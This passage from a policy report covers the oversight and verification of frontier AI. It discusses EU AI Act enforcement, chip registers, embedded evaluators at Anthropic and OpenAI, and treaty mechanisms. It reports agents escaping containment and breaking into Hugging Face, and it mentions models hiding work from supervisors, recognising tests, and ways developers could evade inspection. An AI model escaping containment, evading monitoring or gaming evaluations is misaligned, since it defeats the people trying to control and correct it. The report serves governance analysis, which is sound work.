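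In the meantime, companies can use national guidance, such as the guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, which lists relevant standards. Following a guide does not create the legal presumption of compliance. Because of the delay, the UN Panel's first full report, due in May 2027, could come early enough to influence inspectors and standards bodies.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

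A separate chapter of the Act covers frontier models, and its duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models. Providers must assess and reduce the risks of these models, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

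A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It names loss of control as one of four risks that every provider of such a model must analyse, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is very close to the UN Panel's definition. Companies must look for warning signs such as deception or resistance to changes in a model's goals. They must also decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and go ahead only if the model stays within that limit, but each company sets its own.

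The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, counted from when they become aware of it. A company with poor monitoring therefore has more time after the breach to report it. For example, the days OpenAI needed to recognise its own agents at Hugging Face would not count towards the five.

Commitment 8 of the Code requires providers to assign four responsibilities within the company, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. These duties should make it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else is watching the model, but they do not show that anyone could stop it.

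By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer had signed. Companies that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

### Sixty scientists and the qualified alert

The Commission appointed the Act's own scientific panel on 1 June 2026, after an open call for applications the previous summer. The panel has 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires one to three members from each EU country and from each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable candidates apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. The Commission's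 list of members also includes Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel.

The EU panel's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than the UN's. During their term, members may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider if this could affect their independence. The four UN Panel members with primary posts at large technology firms would struggle to qualify. The EU also publishes every member's declaration of interests.

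The panel is less independent of the regulator. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and chooses who works on each task. Its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, helps run the secretariat. But members can start preparing an alert without waiting for a request.

A qualified alert is a formal warning about a particular general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and reasons and name a contact at the company. Issuing an alert takes a majority vote, or 31 of the panel's 60 members, whereas the UN Panel needs wording that all 40 of its members can accept.

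The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks and decide whether to use its powers against the company or close the alert. If it first asks for more information, the two weeks start when it receives the answer. The office must give reasons if it refuses to request information for the panel, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

Panel members can also seek evidence without issuing an alert. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a member in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a company, provided a third of the panel agrees. If the Office approves, only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task see the documents.

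### From a warning to a fine

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties. They allow increasingly severe responses:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, directly or through independent experts |
| 93 | Require the company to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
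| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can use these powers without an alert, though the Act names an alert as a particular reason to evaluate a model. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A company can also be fined for withholding information or refusing access to its model, so it cannot safely avoid a bad result by keeping inspectors out.

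A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out what that access can include. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure it runs on. Inspectors can have the same access as employees, and more if necessary. They could use it to run their own stop tests or examine the model's internal activity.

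The Commission can require a company to switch off logs that would show what the inspectors are doing, which makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions and train its model to pass. The model could still recognise that it is being evaluated.

In urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if it has provisionally found a breach. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, and investigative steps interrupt that period.

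### The first months of enforcement

The Commission used the powers in August to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

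OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily supplied documents about the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October. Virkkunen said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot escape.

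The scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and contributed questions to the requests. The companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

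Early in December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had announced no fine or recall under these powers. The panel does not appear to have issued an alert, so the alert procedure remains untested. The incidents were front-page news before the panel could have warned anyone, and so far it has contributed expertise to help decide what to ask.

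The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A two-week deadline for an alert is reasonable if it only requires choosing the next step, but testing a frontier model with such a small team could take much longer.

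### Does the duty reach the people who have control?

Critics of Article 14 worry that it will make junior employees responsible for machines they cannot really control. If the system wrongly rejects a loan applicant, the provider can point to the override button and the bank can blame the officer who did not press it. An expert quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see oversight "as a panacea", although reviewers sometimes judge poorly and often cannot tell how a model reached its result. In tests, tired reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands, which makes this worry more serious.

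The Act partly answers it. The design duty falls on the provider, and deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a bank gave an officer only ten seconds per application, that would be evidence against the bank. But the Act requires only that officers can remain aware of automation bias, and an officer who is aware of it may still give in to it. A standard that required tests with planted faults and a minimum catch rate would protect officers better, because a poor result would reveal a badly designed job before an officer could be blamed for a real mistake.

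The rules for frontier models have a similar weakness at company level, because companies decide much of what counts as safe. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies are not accountable for decisions such as which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. She would require them to disclose these decisions in a common public format, without dictating what they decide. Inspectors could then compare companies, but a regulator would still need a threshold to judge that a company had too little control.

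The Act also regulates only the EU market. It covers foreign companies that offer models there, and many would rather adapt a model for everyone than maintain a separate European version. But a company could release its newest model elsewhere first. A recall would remove a model from the EU but not from the United States, and an agent running there could still attack a European company. The EU can make careless development more expensive for firms that want European customers. That gives it considerable leverage, but less than a worldwide rule would provide.

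The Act is hardest to apply to models that never reach a customer. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were in training and evaluation when they escaped. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such incidents. One of the recitals, which explain the Act in its opening pages, also suggests that a model is not on the market if a company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might rely on this to keep a powerful model for its own research.

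Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument is strongest if the escaped model, or a close relative, was also on sale in the EU, because a provider's duty to manage the risks of a marketed model plausibly covers that model's development. The Act also excludes real-world testing from the research exemption, but an accidental escape does not fit that provision well, since nobody planned the test.

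*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), written by a member of the EU panel, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act but that companies may not have to report future ones. If the same behaviour occurred in a model that its developer never intended to sell, the Commission might have no clear power to ask about it, and the EU panel might have nothing to base an alert on.

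### What the UN could copy

Even without a regulator, the UN Panel could adopt several of the EU panel's working methods. It could publish its members' interests and let a majority issue an urgent warning, with any dissent printed beside it. Its thematic briefs could follow the form of a qualified alert, which names the model and gives the facts and the reasons for concern. Excluding company employees would be harder, because governments would have to change the terms on which the General Assembly appoints members.

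Setting a deadline for replies to warnings would also require governments' agreement, but not an enforcement agency. The General Assembly could ask states with frontier developers to report, within a month of each warning, what they had done in response. A state could ignore the request, but its failure to reply would be on record.

The EU can demand a model's weights because a company that refuses faces a fine and could lose access to the EU market. The UN has no market from which to exclude a company, so it could not enforce such a demand in the same way. The UN Panel could still suggest questions for the AI Office to put to a company, but the Office could decline, and it could share confidential answers only if EU law allowed it.

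## How outsiders could check that a rule on AI is kept

The European Commission can now demand access to the computers that an AI model runs on, but an inspector with that access still has to know what to look for. Suppose a law or treaty requires every developer of a frontier model to keep it under human control. Outsiders could check the company's inputs, its conduct or its model's behaviour, and each kind of check proves something different:

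| Check | Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chip sales, electricity use, satellite images of data centres | Somebody has the computing power for a large training run | Whether anyone can control the resulting model |
| Conduct | Logs, staffing, stop drills, incident reports | The company follows its own procedures | Whether the procedures would work against a capable agent |
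| Behaviour | Tests of the model | The model obeyed during the test | Whether it will obey afterwards, especially if it recognised the test |

Proposals for international agreements on frontier AI rely mostly on checking inputs such as chips, which inspectors can count without reading a company's code.

### How many chips a large training run needs

Suppose a treaty requires outside testing of any model whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, after allowing for the time it spends waiting for data. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so:

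operations per chip = 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21

chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts. At that rate, the training run would draw about 32 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 25,000 American homes.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment can reveal the site. A 10-megawatt data centre fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A program that classifies buildings from satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100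 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

The 32,000-chip site would be hard to hide, but a determined government might manage it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be difficult to hide. A violator could also use fewer chips for longer, and with 10,000 chips the same run would take about 290 days.

Inspectors could also follow the chips from the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A register could record each new chip from production to its installation in a known data centre. This would work better than searching for hidden buildings, but it would not cover chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's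 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million untraced, and the training run in the example would need only 3% of those.

Chips could also be smuggled. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border detectors can pick up radioactive material but not AI chips. A registered chip could, however, help to prove its own location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check in which trusted servers send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within roughly 1,000 kilometres of the server. The paper rates this method as not invasive, unlike physical inspections, but less established.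 Using it first in export controls would let governments test it before a treaty depended on it.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A registered data centre might be training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell which, and later work has built on it. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would record the training data and settings, and inspectors would repeat parts of the training to check whether, starting from one snapshot, the recorded data and settings produce the next.

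Inspectors would need to repeat only a small sample of the segments in a developer's record. Suppose the developer has falsified 5% of them to conceal a forbidden run. If the inspectors chose 60 segments at random, the probability that all were genuine would be 0.95^60, or about 5%, so they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. This check would not reveal anything about chips missing from the register.

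Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine this idea with several others. They describe six "layers" of verification, which they designed to be largely independent so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them:

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
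| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | Needs research; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |
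| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Has precedents, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Governments collect their own evidence | Already possible, but hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested under attack. They expect that cheats could get round the three technical layers until research progresses substantially. Governments that wanted a treaty soon would therefore have to rely mainly on people. The value of whistleblowers depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal those staff are to the people responsible for it.

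The need to protect trade secrets is one reason the checks are technically complex. A developer's weights may be worth billions, and no government would let a rival's inspectors copy them. The inspectors could instead use a small group of computers that both sides had examined and physically secured. These computers would repeat the chosen segments of training and output only whether the results matched. Repeating the training can give slightly different numbers even when nobody has cheated, so the two sides would also have to agree on how large a difference to accept.

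Some rules would require much closer monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that lets monitored chips run existing models but not train large new ones. It suggests catching forbidden research with software that classifies users' prompts and the models' answers and tool use. If such a system covered most AI chips, it could monitor a large share of what people ask AI. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and they would limit it to operations that use thousands of chips for months.

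### A verified training run is not a controllable model

None of these checks on chips would show whether people can direct, constrain or stop the model. Two developers could each use 32,000 chips for 90 days and have the same electricity bills, yet one could end up with an agent that always stops when told to and the other with an agent that hides its work from its supervisors. In the summer of 2026, a perfect register of chips would have shown only that OpenAI, a known company, was using its own data centres to train and test its own models.

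Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Inspectors might verify that a model's training used fewer than a certain number of operations, or that it scored below a certain level in a risk test. Someone would still need to show that these thresholds address the danger. For human control, as for biological weapons, what inspectors can observe falls short of what governments want to know.

Input checks can still support a rule on control. If a developer kept a powerful model for internal use and never told the regulator, a large unexplained training run would give the regulator a reason to ask. A dishonest company might submit an obedient version of its model for testing and run another version for its own work. Inspectors could repeat parts of the training and check what the chips run to see whether the tested model is the one in use.

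Knowing where the chips are would also help in an emergency. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power to a whole data centre as a last resort that works even when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. Cutting the power would stop an agent at that site, but not any copies it had already made elsewhere.

### Records, drills and incident reports

Checks on a company's conduct are more relevant to human control, because control depends on the company's staff and procedures as well as on its model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders should examine, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it uses a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.

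Inspectors could first check staffing records to see whether someone with the authority to stop the agents is on duty whenever agents are running, including overnight. They could then arrive unannounced, pick a running agent at random, and time how long staff take to halt it and everything it has started. This drill would test the staff, their tools and the model together. But an agent that is updating a spreadsheet has little reason to resist, so a successful drill would not show that staff could stop an agent that was trying to evade them.

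Incident reports are harder to interpret. A company that reports no incidents may have well-behaved agents or may not notice when they misbehave, and a company with better monitoring will probably report more. Inspectors could therefore stage harmless violations and count how many the company detects. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR has already helped OpenAI stress-test its monitoring, and the two have provisionally agreed on another assessment.

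A company writes its own records, so inspectors would also need evidence it does not control. In July 2026, an inspector comparing OpenAI's incident log with Hugging Face's complaint would presumably have found a break-in that OpenAI had not yet recognised as its own. Interviews could also provide such evidence if staff were free to speak without a manager present.

The evaluator METR tried a voluntary version of such a review for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not the company was about to release a model. But the companies decided which private information METR could publish.

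Timing matters for tests of behaviour too. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble started much earlier in development. A company can also refuse a voluntary test. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

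### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest existing model for inspecting a frontier developer is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to the idea in September 2026 and compared the assessors to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised assessors "employee-like access" too.

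Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Its answer is to let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later. The published terms differ considerably:

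| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, with a commitment to ongoing access | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and workspace | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
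| Publication | No company veto | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

Some of the details on METR come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each group's terms.

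OpenAI's other two agreements have different aims. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

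Several researchers complained that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz gives the company some credit because nobody forced it to admit assessors.

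The limits on talking to staff could matter a great deal for human control, because employees are likely to know which alarms everyone ignores and whether the off switch has ever worked. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, but readers would not know whether the missing information was a rumour or a real fault.

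The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is another large gap. OpenAI's agents were still in training and evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, so the public might never learn of a similar finding by Transluce. Transluce's unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can pressure the company's managers, but it is not a regulator.

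### What readers of a redacted report can verify

METR's first results from Anthropic show both the value of deep access and its main weakness. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider could hardly have made that judgement without seeing what METR saw, which included a private version of the risk report and many other internal data.

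Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust, because it states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe which kinds of evidence were missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

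A committee of the British House of Commons asked to see the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial reasons for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

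Anthropic's worry about competitors is reasonable, and there could be a safety reason for it as well as a commercial one if the evidence would help others build more dangerous models. But the redactions make METR's findings difficult to use in enforcement. A regulator could hardly fine a company based on evidence it had not seen, and the company could not easily contest a finding without revealing that evidence. Courts deal with similar problems in competition cases by letting a few people see confidential documents. A parliamentary committee or the EU's AI Office could do the same if it had staff who could understand the documents.

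Evaluators also have to protect developers' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with codenames for the most sensitive projects. METR has since reported two security incidents, including one in which a key for using public models was stolen, though it believes no sensitive information was accessed. Each additional inspector adds another way a developer's secrets could leak, and companies will use this argument to keep inspection teams small.

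### Who can send the assessors away

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could at its discretion revoke any authority METR has there. The contract may contain some protection, such as a notice period, but no law requires Anthropic to keep METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their conclusions. OpenAI's first agreements with outside assessors expire within months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

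Gyges also doubts METR's independence because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR acknowledges. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Few people understand frontier models, though, and many of them know one another. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one conflict of interest, but OpenAI still decides which of Transluce's requests for access to grant.

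The arrangement can discourage concealment even without legal force. If a company expelled its assessors just before an important release, journalists and regulators would notice. Assessors may also publish the limits on their work, which gives them some protection against quiet obstruction. Transluce plans to list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. But a company falling behind a competitor might accept the bad publicity, and the arrangement puts no such pressure on a developer that has never admitted assessors.

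### Cheaper training and scattered sites

Checks on inputs will become harder as developers need fewer operations to produce the same abilities. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the limits in several proposed agreements, some of which are already low. For each limit, the same calculation as above gives the size of the site that inspectors would have to find:

| Training operations | Where the figure appears | Chips for 90 days | Approximate load |
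|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Limit in two of the proposals | 320,000 | 320 megawatts |
| 10^26 | The example above | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk; limit in one proposal | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
| 10^24 | Limit in the strictest proposal | 320 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10^23 | The same proposal's limit on further training of an existing model | 32 | 0.03 megawatts |

Satellite images are reliable only above about 10 megawatts, so they would help with the first two rows but not the others. If better methods cut the number of operations needed to a third every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over two years. Dangerous models would then fall below a treaty's original limit, but if the limit were lowered to cover them, outsiders could no longer find violators.

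A developer could also split the work across sites, for example by using 32 sites with 1,000 chips each instead of one site with 32,000. Each site would draw about one megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has between 1,300 and 30,000 data centres of at least that size. Most have nothing to do with frontier AI. Training across many sites is slower because the chips must keep exchanging results, but researchers are developing methods that need less communication.

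Both changes would weaken a chip register less. The developer would still have to obtain 32,000 chips, and the factories would have a record of those chips however widely the developer scattered them. But small purchases are easier to disguise, and if the limit fell to a few hundred chips, the register would have to cover far more owners. The estimates also leave out consumer graphics cards, which people own in huge numbers and may become more useful for training.

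### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers. Inspectors can count the chips that trained an open-weight model and visit the company that made it, but they cannot follow every copy. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Whoever downloads a copy can retrain it to ignore stop orders, remove any monitoring the developer supplied, and connect it to any tools they choose. Downloaded copies would remain even if a regulator ordered the developer to withdraw the model.

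These models are not far behind the best closed ones. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If that gap persists, inspecting a few leading companies more closely would give governments only a few months before similar abilities became available without inspection.

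Open weights make some checks easier, however. A university in Kenya could test a downloaded model without asking permission or signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers elsewhere could repeat the test on the same file. Nobody would have to trust a redacted report on the model's behavior. But the tests would cover only the published version and would usually come too late to prevent its release.

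The main check on a rule on human control would therefore have to happen before a model is published, while the developer can still withhold it. That check would have to test whether retraining can remove the model's stop mechanism, because a mechanism that a user can remove in an afternoon offers little protection. After release, regulators could still inspect large cloud companies and businesses that run the model for many customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer, though it rates them as novel and relatively invasive. Someone who runs a copy on a few privately owned chips would probably escape these checks.

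### What the UN Panel could do without inspectors

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that most countries depend on AI systems they cannot inspect or audit, and calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". The panel cannot supply inspectors, but it could tell governments which checks are reliable enough to use in a rule.

The most useful figure the Panel could publish is the size of the smallest data centre that outsiders can reliably find, with a range of uncertainty and an update every year. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single study. The Panel could compare it with other published estimates and say how quickly it is going out of date. Negotiators would then know, before agreeing on a limit, whether anyone could check it.

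The Panel could also compare the public reports from assessors at different companies. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other assessors did the same, the Panel could show which kinds of access each company refused and whether similar evidence was repeatedly redacted. Such a review of published material would be well within the Panel's mandate.

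For each claim about human control, the Panel could report who has been able to check it. Independent researchers may have repeated the test, an assessor may have seen unpublished evidence, or the company may be the only source. A claim that staff can stop every agent within a minute would deserve much more confidence if independent researchers had repeated the test than if the company were the only source. The Panel could not compel a company to provide better evidence, but a regulator with that power would know what evidence to request.

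## Legal routes from a scientific finding to a binding rule

A regulator can demand evidence from a company only if a law gives it that power. Governments have several kinds of legal instrument that could carry a duty to keep AI systems under human control:

| Instrument | Who has the duty | How the rule changes | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with protocols and a technical annex | States that ratify each part | New protocols need ratification; a simpler procedure can often change the annex | Whatever the protocol provides, from advice to trade bans |
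| Security Council resolution | All 193 UN members | The Council adopts another resolution | Nothing automatic, though the Council can impose sanctions |
| National law that refers to an international standard | Companies within that country's reach | Automatically with the standard, or when the country adopts a new edition | Fines or a sales ban under national law |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Parties that ratify it, once it is in force | Every party must accept an amendment | Talks between the parties |

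### Conventions and annexes

A framework convention states general aims and sets up regular meetings. Protocols then add specific duties, and an annex holds the details that experts need to revise often, such as test methods. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little more than cooperation on research and monitoring, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on chemicals two years later. This sequence lets governments agree on the easy part first, but a state can join the convention and never ratify the protocol, as the United States did with the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol.

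The annex is the most useful part of a treaty for a fast-changing technology, provided governments can update it. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted several amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, but none took effect because too few countries formally accepted them. Later shipping treaties count a government's silence as acceptance. Under MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, a change to a technical annex normally takes effect on a set date unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. The ozone treaty's adjustment clause is stricter and binds even states that voted against the change.

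Under MARPOL, port authorities can also inspect foreign ships and detain those that don't meet its standards, and they must not treat ships from non-member countries more favourably. A country could similarly test foreign AI models before allowing their sale.

### A resolution that binds every UN member

In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted passing nuclear technology to other countries. The weapons treaties of the time mainly covered governments and dealt poorly with private networks like his. Less than three months later, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws that stop non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No parliament had to ratify it, and it also bound states that had refused to join the treaties.

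A UN Security Council resolution could require each state to make sure that companies on its territory can stop their AI agents. The Council would first have to find that uncontrolled AI threatens international peace and security. At least nine of its 15 members would have to vote for the resolution, and no permanent member could vote against it.

Resolution 1540 leaves the content of the laws largely to each state, requiring only that they be "appropriate" and "effective". States report to a committee that can ask questions and arrange help but cannot punish anyone. If a state passed no law, the Council would need a separate decision to impose sanctions, which a permanent member could veto. India and other countries objected in 2004 that 15 governments should not legislate for the rest. That objection would be stronger for a technical rule that the Council had to revise every year or two.

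### National law tied to a standard

A parliament can act without waiting for other countries. It could require developers to pass the stop test in a named international standard and let its own regulator fine those that fail.

When a law cites a technical standard, the wording of the citation determines who controls the rule afterwards. If the law names one edition, the duty stays the same until the country adopts a newer one. American federal regulations work this way, so a rule can lag years behind the standard it cites. If the law cites the standard "as amended", each revision changes the duty automatically. This is much faster, but it lets a committee abroad change what is illegal at home, and some constitutions restrict such references.

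### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature the first international treaty specifically on AI. Article 8 obliges each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks" (Council of Europe, 2024). Another article calls for testing before first use "where appropriate". The treaty sets no standard for whether people can stop a system.

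The Council of Europe's AI treaty covers public authorities and the companies that act for them. For other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The EU's choice adds little for companies there, because the European Commission (2025) proposed to implement the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law.

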